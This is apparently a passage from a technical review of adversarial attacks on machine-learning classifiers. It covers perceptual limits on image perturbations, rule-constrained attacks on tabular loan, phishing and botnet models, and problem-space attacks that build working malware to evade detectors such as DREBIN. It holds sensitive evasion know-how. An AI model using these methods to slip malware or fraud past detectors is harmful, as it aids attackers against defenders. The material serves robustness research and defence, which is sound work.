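Researchers originally used norm balls because people would not notice a small enough change. But distance in a norm is a poor guide to what people see. Gilmer and colleagues give the example of moving a whole image sideways by one pixel, which is a large change in every norm but hardly anyone would notice. In a black image of 28 by 28 pixels with a white vertical line, one pixel wide, from top to bottom, moving the line one pixel turns 28 white pixels black and 28 black pixels white. The L0 and L1 distances are both 56, the L2 distance is about 7.5 and the L∞ distance is 1, the largest possible. Moving the line 20 pixels would give the same four distances. Yet Mądry and colleagues found that digits altered by an L2 distance of only 4.5 could confuse a person.

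Images at the same distance from an original can also look very different. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a set of pictures at the same L2 distance from one photograph, some of which look almost identical to it and others plainly damaged. Raising or lowering ε does not help, because every value allows some visible changes and excludes some invisible ones. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) adds that removing a few important edges from an image can change what people see in it while the distance stays small.

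The usual limits don't guarantee that changes are invisible. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) reports that a minority of its images altered within an L∞ limit of 8/255 look different on close inspection. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), people who knew that some images were altered flagged 42% of the attacked ones at a limit of 16 and 27.4% at a limit of 8 (presumably out of 255). They also flagged some clean images, so these percentages overstate how well they could tell attacked images from clean ones.

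Carlini and colleagues accept that norm limits are a "highly limited" description of real attackers, but defend them because they define the allowed changes exactly, so a claim that a model is robust within a limit can be tested and refuted. They also argue that a model that fails within a small limit will almost certainly fail against realistic attackers, although robustness within the limit proves nothing about attacks that exceed it.

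The argument about failure is sound when the real attacker can make every change in the ball, such as an ad network that controls every pixel of its advertisement. It is weaker for an attacker who can only put a sticker on a road sign, because the change that fools the model may be impossible to make with a sticker. The argument also does not establish whether the failure matters to attackers who, like spammers, do not need to keep their changes small.

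Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023) argue in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* that norm balls are also worth keeping because they allow proofs. A certificate is a proof that no input within ε of x changes the label. For the linear classifier above, the formula ε = score / ‖w‖* provides one, since it shows that no change with an L2 size below 0.12 can succeed. Exact certificates for neural networks can take impractically long to compute, but approximate methods can certify some inputs quickly. Nobody can write such a proof for "looks the same to a person" because that condition has no known formula.

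### Rotations, shifts and transported brightness

Some alternatives keep an exact limit but apply it to something other than pixel values. An attacker who may rotate an image by up to 10 degrees either way and shift it by up to 2 pixels in each direction chooses three numbers. Trying every whole degree and whole pixel gives 21 × 5 × 5 = 525 images, few enough to test one by one. The allowed images do not form a norm ball around the original, but Mangal and colleagues note that researchers can put a norm limit on the angle and the shifts and reuse the methods they developed for pixels.

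Wasserstein distance measures how much brightness has to move, and how far, to turn one image into another. It is the smallest possible total of the amount moved times the distance moved. Moving the white line by one pixel gives a distance of 28, and moving it by 20 pixels gives 560, so this measure distinguishes two changes that the norms cannot. In its basic form, it requires both images to have the same total brightness. The attacker can therefore shift edges and warp shapes slightly but cannot brighten the whole picture, even by an amount nobody would notice.

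### Learned measures of similarity

Another approach is to let a neural network measure how similar two images look. The most common such measure is LPIPS, short for Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity. As *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* defines it, a computer feeds both images into an image classifier, records the activity in each layer, rescales it so that no layer dominates, and joins the results into one long list, φ(x). The distance is then

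d(x, x′) = ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖₂

The permitted set is thus an L2 ball in the network's internal activity, which can have a very complicated shape among the images themselves. There is no simple way to project onto it. One of the attacks in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* avoids projection by maximising

L(f, x′, y) − λ · max(0, d(x, x′) − ε)

The second term is zero inside the limit and a growing penalty outside it. The attack adjusts λ until it finds a successful image within the limit. In 2020, the attack reduced the most robust classifier tested to 2.4% accuracy on a subset of ImageNet.

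LPIPS handles small movements better than the norms do. In *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, cropping two pixels and resizing the image gave an LPIPS distance of 0.074, close to the 0.067 for the attack with a limit of 8/255. Saving the image as a high-quality JPEG gave 0.006.

However, attackers can fool a perceptual similarity measure as well as the classifier. *E-LPIPS* (2019) describes images that are close under LPIPS but look clearly different to people, and others that look nearly the same but are far apart under it. *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023) found that imperceptible changes could often reverse which of two images a measure rated as more similar to a third. Mangal and colleagues conclude that an attacker could fool the classifier and the similarity network together, which would make any certificate based on that network worthless.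 Researchers still use such measures to set budgets. *DASH* (2025) combines several norm-based attacks and limits the result with LPIPS and two other measures of image quality.

Asking people is a more reliable way to tell whether a change is noticeable. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) tested six attacks that have no limit on pixel distance, three that recolour images and three that use diffusion models (the technology behind many image generators). In all, 346 people rated images from −2, "definitely modified", to +2, "definitely real". To count as imperceptible, an attack's images had to score within 0.2 of real photographs on average, and none of the six came close. The least noticeable attack scored −0.52, compared with 0.59 for real photographs in the same trial, and fooled the classifier only 8% of the time. The most successful attack used obvious recolouring and fooled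 the classifier 92% of the time, even though the classifier had been adversarially trained with an L∞ limit.

Automatic measures did badly in the same study. A combined score from eight of them ranked the obvious recolouring first. Among 15 measures that compare each altered image with its original, even the best rarely correlated above 0.3 with people's ratings. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* had reported that LPIPS agreed well with human judgements. Part of the gap may arise because Fazlija and colleagues asked raters to judge whether each image looked suspicious on its own, while the 15 measures estimate how far it is from the original. One of the diffusion attacks produced pictures only vaguely like the originals, and people still found them more convincing than most of the recoloured ones.

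### Images with no starting point

An attacker who generates an image from scratch has no original to stay close to. Salvatore and colleagues keep the gradient steps and clipping of PGD but remove its distance limit. They start from random noise and take steps until the network gives some class, such as "cat", a probability above 90%. The resulting images can still look like noise to a person. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the images it confidently labels as one class vary in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible directions, while real photographs of that class vary in about 10. A set that extends in nearly every direction is likely to pass close to any given image, which would explain why small perturbations work so well. Across 18 networks, those with smaller sets of confidently labeled images had higher robust accuracy, but even the most robust remained far from human vision.

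Noise is a somewhat unfair test, since classifiers learn to tell objects apart, not to recognise that an image contains no object. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, instead searched among the outputs of an image generator, so that people could still say what the pictures showed. The search controlled 130 numbers. The generator turns 128 of them, its random input, into a picture, and the other two set the mixture of two classes, such as lion and race car. The search was again limited by a norm ball, but on the generator's random input instead of the image. It kept the 128 numbers within an L2 distance of 11.5 from zero, about as far out as the generator's training inputs usually were. The search needed no gradients, because in each round it tried 22 candidates and moved towards the better ones.

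Reznik and colleagues used four adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers to make 1,008 pictures, each meant to be confidently labelled as one class by one classifier and as a different class by another. They then asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. Each classifier agreed with people 49% to 51% of the time on the pictures made with it. The average had to be about 50%, because two classifiers that always disagree cannot both match a person's answer. The informative result is that people did not consistently side with any of the four.

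A fairer comparison uses 17 other robust models that were not used to make the pictures. They agreed with people 67% of the time on average, while people agreed with one another 81% of the time. The pictures were still chosen to make robust classifiers disagree, so the gap on ordinary photographs may well be smaller.

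## Rules that valid data records must obey

Banks, hospitals and network operators use models to classify records in tables, known as tabular data. The fields in a record depend on one another, so an attacker who changes one number will often produce a record that could not exist. Researchers use the term "domain constraint" for a rule that every genuine record obeys. Images have few such constraints, because almost any grid of pixel values is an image, even if it shows only noise.

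Suppose a lender charges no interest, so the monthly instalment is the amount divided by the term, and offers terms of only 36 or 60 months. A loan of 12,000 over 36 months has an instalment of 333. The lender's model rejects this application but would accept one with an instalment of 250. The applicant can't change the instalment alone, because it must equal 12,000 divided by 36. A 48-month term would give 250, but the lender doesn't offer one. If the amount stays at 12,000, the only other valid instalment is 200, over 60 months. An applicant willing to borrow less could reach 250 with a loan of 9,000 over 36 months, so the valid instalments depend on which other fields the attacker may change.

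For tabular data, the permitted set is the part of the norm ball in which records obey every rule:

U(x) = { x′ : ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε and x′ ⊨ Ω }

Here Ω is the list of rules and ⊨ means "satisfies". A crafted record in this set is a valid example. The attacks below change the numbers that the model receives, and building a real program or web page with those numbers is a further problem.

### Four kinds of rule and a grammar for them

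*A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space* (Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues, 2021) introduces a small language for writing four kinds of rules that valid records must obey, so that one attack program can work on data about loans, network traffic or web addresses.

| Kind | What it restricts | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Immutability | Which fields the attacker can change | The lender fills in some fields itself |
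| Bounds | The lowest and highest value of a field | The loan amount stays within the range of past loans |
| Type | Whether a field holds a continuous number, a whole number or a category | The term is 36 or 60 months |
| Relation | How fields depend on one another | A borrower's open accounts cannot outnumber their total accounts |

The grammar has two lines, in which a vertical bar separates the alternatives:

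ω := ω₁ ∧ ω₂ | ω₁ ∨ ω₂ | ψ₁ ⪰ ψ₂ | f ∈ {ψ₁, …, ψₖ}

ψ := c | f | ψ₁ ⊕ ψ₂ | xᵢ

A rule ω is a comparison (⪰) between two numerical expressions using <, ≤, =, ≠, ≥ or >, a statement that a field takes one of several listed values, or two rules joined by "and" (∧) or "or" (∨). A numerical expression ψ is a constant c, a field f, a field's value xᵢ at the starting point, or two expressions combined by addition, subtraction, multiplication or division (⊕).

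The loan rules become (instalment = amount / term) ∧ (term ∈ {36, 60}). The grammar includes xᵢ so that rules can refer to the original record. The rule f = xᵢ makes a field immutable, and f ≥ xᵢ lets the attacker only increase it, which suits network traffic in which an attacker can add connections but not remove them. An if-then rule is written as an "or", so "if the address contains 'http', it contains a slash" becomes "the count of 'http' is zero, or the count of slashes is above zero".

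Real loans carry interest, and the rule that Simonetto and colleagues wrote for records from the American company Lending Club is

I = L · R(1 + R)^T / ((1 + R)^T − 1)

where I is the instalment, L the amount, R the interest rate per month and T the term. At 1% a month, a loan of 12,000 costs about 399 a month over 36 months and 267 over 60. The grammar has no powers, but with only two possible terms one can write the rule as two cases, each using repeated multiplication.

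The distance limit can exclude changes that all the rules allow. Simonetto and colleagues scaled fields to run from 0 to 1 and let the attacker change a loan record by an L2 distance of at most 0.2. If 36 months becomes 0 and 60 months becomes 1, switching the term changes the record by a distance of 1, five times the limit, and so does switching any yes-or-no field. A real applicant could make either change by ticking a different box. Simonetto and colleagues keep the limit so that changes stay hard to notice, but a bank clerk who sees only one version of the record has nothing to compare it with.

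### Turning rules into penalties

An attack that follows gradients has to measure how badly a record breaks a rule, as well as check whether it does. Simonetto and colleagues therefore translate each rule into a penalty that is zero when the record obeys the rule and grows the further the record is from obeying it.

| Rule | Penalty |
| --- | --- |
| ψ₁ ≤ ψ₂ | max(0, ψ₁ − ψ₂) |
| ψ₁ < ψ₂ | max(0, ψ₁ − ψ₂ + τ), with τ tiny |
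| ψ₁ = ψ₂ | the absolute difference between ψ₁ and ψ₂ |
| ψ is one of several values | the distance to the nearest of them |
| ω₁ and ω₂ | the sum of the two penalties |
| ω₁ or ω₂ | the smaller of the two penalties |

Before any rescaling, an instalment of 250 on the 36-month loan has a penalty of 83. Also changing the term to 48 months removes that penalty but adds one of 12, the distance from 48 to the nearest permitted term. This second penalty rises until 48 months and then falls, so an attack that moves from 36 months to 60 in small steps may turn back before reaching 48.

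Constrained projected gradient descent, or CPGD, adapts PGD by subtracting the penalties from the loss. It searches the norm ball for the record that maximises

L(f, x′, y) − Σ penalty(x′, ω), summed over the rules ω in Ω

Some penalties are non-convex or have no usable gradient. CPGD leaves these out of the sum and handles them in a repair step that directly adjusts the record after each move.

The alternative from the same paper, MOEVA, is an evolutionary search and uses no gradients.

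1. Make many copies of the original record, which obeys the rules.
2. Create new candidates by combining the fields of two existing ones, then alter some of the changeable fields at random.
3. Score every candidate on the model's confidence in the true label, the distance from the original, and the total penalty.
4. Keep the candidates that no other candidate beats overall, meaning that none is at least as good on all three scores and better on one. Return to step 2.

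A random alteration can change a value from 36 months to 60 without passing through 48. MOEVA also works on random forests, which combine many decision trees and have no gradient to follow.

The 2021 tests on two small neural networks show how hard it is to fool a model with a record that obeys the rules. Each figure is the percentage of original records for which the attack succeeded.

| Attack | Loans: obeyed rules | Loans: fooled model | Loans: both | Botnet: obeyed rules | Botnet: fooled model | Botnet: both |
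| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PGD | 0 | 22.2 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| PGD, then a solver | 2.4 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| CPGD | 61.7 | 22.0 | 9.9 | 0 | 17.6 | 0 |
| MOEVA | 100 | 99.9 | 97.5 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The botnet data describe traffic on a university network, some of it from computers that criminals had taken over. PGD fooled the model trained on these data every time, but with records that could not exist. When a mathematical solver replaced those records with nearby ones that obeyed the rules, the model classified all of them correctly. CPGD also failed on these data. Simonetto and colleagues attribute this failure to the 360 relations between fields, whose penalties pull the search in conflicting directions.

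In the loan results, PGD fooled the model less than a quarter as often as MOEVA, even though PGD had looser rules.

### CAPGD and the combined attack

Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) suspected that CPGD was weak because of how it searched, so they rebuilt it as CAPGD in *Constrained Adaptive Attack*. CAPGD starts with large steps and halves them when progress stalls, whereas CPGD followed a fixed schedule. Each step keeps some of the momentum of the previous one. The attack runs twice, once from the original record and once from a random point in the norm ball, in case small steps from the original reach only invalid records.

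CAPGD also repairs the record after every step. If a rule defines a field by an equation, CAPGD recomputes that field from the others. When the attack lowers the instalment to 250, the repair sets it back to 333, so only changes to the amount or the term last. Repair comes after the projection onto the norm ball and can move the record back outside it, so a final check discards any record that is too far from the original, breaks a rule or still gets the correct label.

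Repair matters most where rules contain equations. On the loan data, removing repair raised one model's accuracy under attack from 6.3% to 30.4%. On phishing addresses, removing it made almost no difference, presumably because those rules are mostly inequalities and if-then statements, which leave little to recompute.

The combined attack, CAA, runs CAPGD first and then runs MOEVA, a slower search, only on the records where CAPGD failed. Easy records take about a second. CAA was up to five times as fast as MOEVA alone.

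Simonetto and colleagues tested the attacks on four data sets and five neural network architectures, with an L2 limit of 0.5. They attacked only records of the class an attacker would want to escape, such as phishing addresses or rejected loans. The table gives robust accuracy, in per cent, under CAPGD and then under MOEVA. Lower numbers mean a stronger attack.

| Architecture | Phishing | Loans | Patient survival | Botnet |
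| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TabTransformer | 10.9 / 18.2 | 27.1 / 10.7 | 48.0 / 59.2 | 95.3 / 95.3 |
| RLN | 12.6 / 23.6 | 0.2 / 0.8 | 61.8 / 67.7 | 97.8 / 94.0 |
| VIME | 56.3 / 56.5 | 2.6 / 24.1 | 51.4 / 59.4 | 95.1 / 40.8 |
| STG | 72.6 / 58.2 | 55.5 / 55.4 | 65.1 / 68.8 | 95.3 / 95.3 |
| TabNet | 19.3 / 17.5 | 6.3 / 0.8 | 10.2 / 13.9 | 96.1 / 0.0 |

CAPGD had the lower figure in ten of the twenty cases and MOEVA in eight, though some of the gaps are tiny. CAA matched or beat every other attack in all but one case.

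On the botnet data, CAPGD had no effect. TabNet's accuracy stayed at 96.1% under CAPGD but fell to zero under MOEVA, so a test using only gradients would have made TabNet look secure. Withstanding MOEVA is also only partial evidence of security, because a longer search may succeed. RLN kept 94.0% accuracy after 100 rounds of search, but fell below 40% after 200 rounds and to zero after 1,000. TabTransformer and STG still withstood the attack after 1,000 rounds.

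### How to count an invalid record

If an attack returned a record that broke a rule, Simonetto and colleagues counted it as correctly classified. TabNet's 96.1% therefore shows only that CAPGD never fooled TabNet with a record that obeyed the rules. CAPGD may still have fooled it with records that broke them. Under this method, the PGD attack that fooled the 2021 botnet model every time would leave the model's accuracy unchanged. The 2021 table is more informative because it reports failures to fool the model separately from failures to obey the rules.

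Counting this way makes sense if invalid records can't help the attacker. *Constrained Adaptive Attacks* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the work, describes a monitoring system that quarantines any input that breaks a rule and tells the attacker it was rejected. Network traffic may not even need that check, because software computes the statistics from real packets, so they agree with one another however strange the packets are. But if applicants type the numbers into a form and nobody checks them, an instalment of 250 on a 36-month loan of 12,000 reaches the model. The rule then offers no protection, and a robust accuracy that assumes it does is too high.

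A defender can also add rules. In 2021 Simonetto and colleagues gave their models extra yes-or-no fields, each recording whether exactly one of two existing fields was at or above its average, and required the attacker to keep the new fields consistent with the existing ones. The MOEVA attack's success rate fell from 100% to zero on botnet traffic and from 97.5% to 80.4% on loans, though I am wary of the loan result.

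The defender computes the extra fields, yet any change in them counts toward the attacker's distance limit. A single flip is a change of 1, while the limit for the loan data is 0.2. Part of the gain may come from counting these changes.

### Rules learned from data

Writing rules by hand takes expertise, especially for records with hundreds of fields. In *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints*, Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues (2021) used an algorithm by Leslie Valiant to learn the rules from genuine records. The algorithm starts with every possible rule of a certain form and deletes any rule that at least one genuine record breaks.

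Suppose network records show the service SSH running over the protocol TCP, NTP over UDP, and DNS over both. DNS over UDP violates the candidate rule "the protocol is TCP or the service is NTP". The rule "the protocol is TCP or the service is DNS or NTP" holds for all the records, and in effect forbids SSH over UDP.

If the list of candidate rules contains every possible rule, the rules that survive allow only exact copies of the training records. Sheatsley and colleagues instead used the most permissive form of rule, which gives the attacker the most freedom, and still got 5,330 rules for network records with 11 fields and 1,995 for phishing websites with 10.

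Up to 82% of the examples crafted with PGD broke at least one learned rule. Sheatsley and colleagues then used a solver to make the examples obey the rules by changing at most a fifth of the fields, and counted those it could not fix as correctly classified. This restored up to 34% of the model's accuracy on phishing sites. They also designed an attack that changes the single most influential field at each step. After ten steps, at most 10% of its examples broke a rule, compared with nearly 60% for PGD. They argue that in tabular data, which fields an attacker can change matters more than how far, so they prefer to limit the number of fields changed (the L0 limit).

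A learned rule may reflect a coincidence in the data. To check, Sheatsley and colleagues learned rules from the training records alone and applied them to genuine records held back for testing. Only 1.7% of the network records and 0.45% of the phishing records broke a rule, so coincidences can't explain most of the 82%. The check is weaker evidence about a determined attacker, who has reason to look for combinations that are possible but rare. Hand-written rules have the same problem when their bounds come from data. Simonetto and colleagues set each bound on the loan data at the most extreme value in the training set, which forbids a loan even slightly larger than the largest in that set.

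### Constrained attacks in 2025 and 2026

CPGD gives every penalty the same fixed weight, so a large gain in the loss can outweigh a broken rule. Nishad, Mukhoty and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation*, let the weights grow instead. If a record breaks a rule by an amount v, their attack adds

λv + (ρ/2)v²

to a total that it tries to minimise, along with the size of the perturbation and a similar term for failing to fool the model. While the record keeps breaking the rule, the attack raises λ by ρv at each step and increases ρ from time to time, until ignoring the rule costs too much.

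On loan data, the new attack succeeded 45.2% of the time, against 19.4% for MOEVA and zero for PGD. With more steps and a MOEVA population ten times as large, MOEVA succeeded 69.4% of the time and the new attack 56.6%, but each of MOEVA's steps then took about six times as long as the new attack's. Nishad and colleagues did not compare the new attack with CAPGD or CAA.

They also looked for a single perturbation that works on every record. Such perturbations fooled a model of medical device traffic on 75.4% of new records but a loan model on only 2.9%. Equations between fields probably explain much of the difference. In the interest-free example, adding 3,600 to the amount and 100 to the instalment keeps 36-month loans valid but makes 60-month loans invalid.

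Nishad and colleagues relied entirely on a learned rule for two water plants. They found a weighted sum of the sensor readings that stays near zero in normal operation, and required crafted records to keep this sum below its mean plus one standard deviation. The rule is crude because it accepts crafted records with large negative sums and, if the sums follow a bell curve, rejects about one in six normal records. The attack's 91.2% success rate at one of the plants is therefore hard to interpret.

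The newest targets are tabular foundation models. Their developers train them on artificial tables, and the models classify new records using labelled examples supplied alongside, with no further training. In *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025) attacked two of them, TabPFNv2 and TabICL. On loans, CAA cut their accuracy from about 60% to 9.0% and 10.2%, while the older STG architecture kept 52.6%. On phishing addresses, TabICL still had 82.9% accuracy under CAPGD but only 20.2% under CAA, so a test with gradients alone would again have greatly overstated its robustness. More rounds of MOEVA lowered the phishing figures further. Djilani and colleagues left out the botnet data, the hardest case for gradient attacks, because its 756 fields exceed the models' limit of 500.

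Some current work still ignores most of the rules. In *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026) attacked newer models that detect malicious network traffic. They kept each field within its observed range but treated every field as changeable and enforced no types or relations. Their source table lists both the standard deviation and the variance of packet length, and the variance is always the square of the standard deviation. They dropped both columns for a different reason, but nothing in the attack would have kept the two consistent. They state that their evasion results reveal a weakness in the model and don't prove that anyone could produce the traffic.

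Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, measured the effect of such rules. They attacked a network intrusion detector with a method designed for images. The attack changed 81.8% of the detector's decisions, partly by writing numbers as large as 247,739 into fields that can only be 0 or 1. When they corrected the types afterwards, by rounding values in whole-number fields and keeping one category per field, the rate fell to 42.9%. When they instead left the records uncorrected and discounted the invalid and far-fetched ones, the rate fell to 0.12%. They did not enforce relations between fields, which they leave to future work, so even the 42.9% may include impossible records.

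An attack designed for tabular data changed 89.2% of the decisions while keeping to the permitted types, more than the image attack changed without any rules. Silva and colleagues also combine their measurements into a robustness score out of 100. The detector's worst-case score was 73 against only the unconstrained image attacks, whose invalid records counted for little in it, and 13 against attacks that kept to the permitted types.

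## Attacks that must produce a working program or file

A malware author needs a program that runs, not just a row of numbers that obeys every rule. The detector computes its numbers from the program, so the author can change them only by changing the code. Researchers therefore distinguish the feature space, which contains the vectors a model receives, from the problem space, which contains real objects such as programs and PDF files.

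A feature mapping φ turns an object z into its feature vector x = φ(z). In DREBIN, an Android malware detector from 2014, each feature stands for something an app may contain, such as a permission, a web address or a particular screen. The feature's value is 1 if the app contains that item and 0 if not.

### Vectors that belong to no program

An attack that works on vectors produces a vector, so the attacker would have to invert φ to get a program, and φ usually has no inverse. Quiring (2021), in *On the Security of Machine Learning Beyond the Feature Space*, explains that several programs can share one vector and that some vectors match no program. In C++, for example, a function call has to be inside a function, so a feature that measures the call's depth in the program's structure can never equal 1, even if an attack computes that value.

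The mapping from code to features usually has no gradient either. The attacker may know exactly how the detector's score responds to each feature, but cannot use that gradient to calculate how to change the code. An app either requests a permission or doesn't, so the attacker can't adjust that feature slightly, as they could the brightness of a pixel.

The effect of a code change on the vector is also hard to predict. Quiring's main example is software that identifies a program's author from the style of the code. An attacker who renames a function must also change the name everywhere the code calls it, or the program won't run, and each of these edits may affect more features. A single edit can also affect several features. For example, declaring a variable changes both the word counts and the features that describe the code's structure.

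Rescaling spreads an edit's effect to other features. If φ scales every vector to length 1, counts of 3 and 4 become 0.6 and 0.8. Raising the first count to 4 turns both values into 0.71, so the second feature falls although its count stayed the same. The effect also depends on where the edit is made. Rewriting one loop may change different features from rewriting another, because the code around them differs.

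### Four constraints on the finished object

Cortellazzi, Quiring and colleagues (2025) give a general description of these attacks in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space [Extended Version]*. They treat an attack as a sequence T of transformations that turns the starting object z into T(z). The original version, which four of them published in 2020, sets four constraints on the attack.

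| Constraint | What it requires | For Android malware |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Available transformations, 𝒯 | The attacker can actually make every change in the sequence | Adding code from other apps |
| Preserved semantics, Υ | The new object gives the same results as the old one in a set of automated tests | The malware still does its harm |
| Plausibility, Π | The new object passes manual checks of whether it is realistic | It resembles a real, working app |
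| Robustness to preprocessing, Λ | Software that cleans up the input first leaves the new object unchanged | A program that strips out unused code finds nothing to remove |

Let Γ stand for all four together. The permitted set then consists of real objects instead of vectors:

U(z) = { T(z) : T(z) ⊨ Γ }

The conditions for semantics, plausibility and preprocessing are, in symbols,

⟦z⟧τ = ⟦T(z)⟧τ for every test τ in Υ

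π(T(z)) = 1 for every check π in Π

A(T(z)) = T(z) for every cleaning program A in Λ

where ⟦z⟧τ is the result of running test τ on z, and π gives 1 to a plausible object and 0 to any other.

Tests are a practical way to define a program's semantics, because no general procedure can decide whether two programs will always behave alike. But tests cover only the behaviour they exercise, so a modified app may pass all of them and still crash on a screen that none of them opened.

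The condition on preprocessing is stricter than an attacker needs. One of the examples in the 2020 version is image compression, which alters almost every image. An attack still succeeds if the model assigns the wrong label after preprocessing, even if the file has changed. The same paper describes an earlier attack on speech recognition as robust to MP3 compression, which makes sense only under this weaker condition.

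In the extended version, Cortellazzi and colleagues replace "robustness to preprocessing" with "absent artifacts". An artifact is a trace of the alteration, which a defender may be able to find without machine learning. The new name arguably describes the attacker's problem better, because a defender who finds a trace can block the file instead of removing the trace.

### Side-effect features

Suppose an attack in the feature space calls for the perturbation δ\*. The attacker adds code intended to produce it, and the vector of the finished program turns out to be

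φ(T(z)) = x + δ\* + η

The extra term η contains the side-effect features, which change only because the object must satisfy Γ. For example, a new call to a system function needs valid parameters and the libraries it depends on, which may activate additional features.

Side effects can make an attack fail. Suppose a linear detector blocks any app that scores above zero, and an attacker's app scores 1.4. Adding a feature with a weight of −1.5 would lower the score to −0.1. But if the code for that feature also adds two other features, with weights of 0.4 and −0.2, the final score is 0.1 and the detector still blocks the app.

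The 2020 version compares η with the projection step in an attack such as PGD. In its illustration of the feature space, a boundary separates malicious vectors from benign ones. A large region contains every vector that obeys the feature-level rules, Ω, and the vectors that also satisfy Γ occupy two smaller, separate areas within it. An attack follows the gradient from x across the boundary to x + δ\*, which is inside the large region but outside both smaller areas. The attacker then has to add η to move the vector into one of those areas.

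In PGD, however, projection is a formula, such as limiting every change to at most ε. Nobody can write Γ as a formula, so the attacker has to change the program and measure η, or estimate η from similar changes.

If x + δ\* is the most benign vector that Ω allows, side effects can't improve on it, because every vector that satisfies Γ also satisfies Ω. If x + δ\* only just crosses the boundary, side effects may raise or lower the score. An attacker who expects side effects therefore has a reason to aim well past the boundary.

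### When a feature-space attack implies a real one

Two theorems from 2020 connect the spaces. Let s(v) be a score that is negative exactly when the classifier gives the vector v the label that the attacker wants. By the first theorem, a real attack can exist only if a feature-space attack does:

if some T(z) ⊨ Γ has s(φ(T(z))) < 0, then some δ ⊨ Ω has s(x + δ) < 0

To prove this, let δ = φ(T(z)) − x, the change that the real attack made to the vector. This δ fools the classifier because x + δ is the vector the classifier received, and it satisfies Ω because Ω contains only rules that follow from Γ. An attacker can therefore search among vectors first, which takes less computation, and give up if no vector works.

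The second theorem gives a sufficient condition. A real attack exists if

some δ ⊨ Ω has s(x + δ) < 0, and

for every δ ⊨ Ω there is a T with T(z) ⊨ Γ and φ(T(z)) = x + δ

The second line means that the attacker can realise every permitted change δ to the vector exactly, with no side effects. An attack exists if even one realisable δ fools the classifier, but the theorem requires every permitted δ to be realisable because an attacker may know that a suitable program exists without knowing how to make it.

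Its proof describes an attacker who can change each feature by any amount without changing the others. This fits someone editing pixels but not the interest-free loan, whose instalment can't change unless the amount or the term does. It usually fails in software because one piece of code affects many features and some combinations of features are impossible. Removing a feature can also break the program. If the attacker can change a few features freely, a corollary shows that they can search among those features alone and always turn the result into a real object.

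The proof of the first theorem requires every vector that a real attack can produce to obey Ω. In practice, people usually write Ω by hand, and a limit chosen for convenience may break this requirement.

Suppose an app scores 2.5 on a linear detector and the attacker can add features that each lower the score by 0.1. Adding 26 of them makes the score negative. If the analyst's Ω allows only 20 changes, the score never falls below 0.5 and no feature-space attack exists, although a working program with 26 additions would evade the detector. This does not contradict the theorem, because the theorem does not apply to this Ω.

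In a 2017 study of Android malware, Grosse and colleagues allowed an attacker to change at most 20 features. The 2020 team reports that evading Sec-SVM, a hardened version of DREBIN, requires changing more than 50 on average. Limits on distance can also exclude workable attacks, because malware, unlike an altered image, doesn't have to resemble its original. *How to Train your Antivirus* (2024) argues that this difference makes it impractical to train a detector against every possible variant.

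Making Ω too tight is worse than making it too loose, because a tight Ω can make a detector look safe when it isn't, while a loose one only lets the search return vectors that nobody can turn into programs. Even when Ω is right, a failed search rules out an attack only if the search was exact. Exact search is often possible with a linear detector and yes-or-no features, but rarely with a neural network.

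### Two ways to search

In a gradient-driven search, the attacker first uses the gradient in feature space to decide which features would help most, then looks for code that contains them. This requires an approximate inverse of φ, such as a stock of code fragments whose features the attacker has already measured.

A problem-driven search starts with the object. The attacker mutates it and uses the classifier's response to choose further mutations. In 2016 Xu, Qi and Evans did this to malicious PDF files with genetic programming, an evolutionary search like MOEVA. Quiring attacked software that identifies a program's author, using Monte Carlo tree search, which explores sequences of code changes and spends more effort on those that begin well. This attack needed only the classifier's scores, so the attacker did not have to know how the classifier had learned. Across programs by 204 programmers,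 it misled the classifier in most cases.

Every candidate in a problem-driven search is a real program, so its measured vector already includes side effects, but the attacker has to extract features and query the classifier repeatedly. A gradient-driven search mostly does arithmetic on vectors, so side effects appear only when the attacker edits the code at the end, and the attack may go wrong then. Some attacks combine the two approaches. In 2018, Rosenberg and colleagues attacked Windows malware detectors by using gradients to choose system calls one at a time.

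### Weaknesses in earlier attacks

The 2020 version uses the same headings to compare ten earlier attacks on targets ranging from image classifiers to malware detectors. Listing the constraints separately reveals problems that a success rate alone would not.

| Target and year | Permitted moves | Check that the result works | Weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PDF malware, 2016 | Add or remove parts of the file | Run it in an isolated test system | Exploited the presence of font objects, a clue that a defender can easily discard |
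| Android malware, 2017 | Add and alter code within the same program | Install and run the app | Apps tended to break after ten or more changes; no preprocessing specified |
| Windows malware, 2018 | Add bytes at the end of the file | None needed, since the extra bytes do nothing | A defender can strip out the bytes; no test of plausibility |
| Windows malware, 2018 (Rosenberg and colleagues) | Insert system calls that do nothing | Compare the sequence of calls and their results | A defender can filter out useless calls, and the method of inserting them is itself a known sign of malware |

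The entry for images gives a maximum perturbation size under both preserved semantics and plausibility. The same norm ball is therefore used for two separate requirements, that the picture still shows the same thing and that nobody notices the change.

The 2020 team chose the headings and entered its own attack in the last column, where it does well, so the overall comparison should be treated with caution. The individual faults are specific enough for others to check. The comparison also depends on what the defender does, since adding useless bytes is a good attack on a detector whose operators never strip them out.

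### The Android study

The team's own attack targeted DREBIN and Sec-SVM. DREBIN adds up the weights of an app's features and blocks the app if the total is above zero. Sec-SVM, from 2017, limits the size of each weight, so an attacker has to change more features to alter the result. The attacker knew everything about both detectors.

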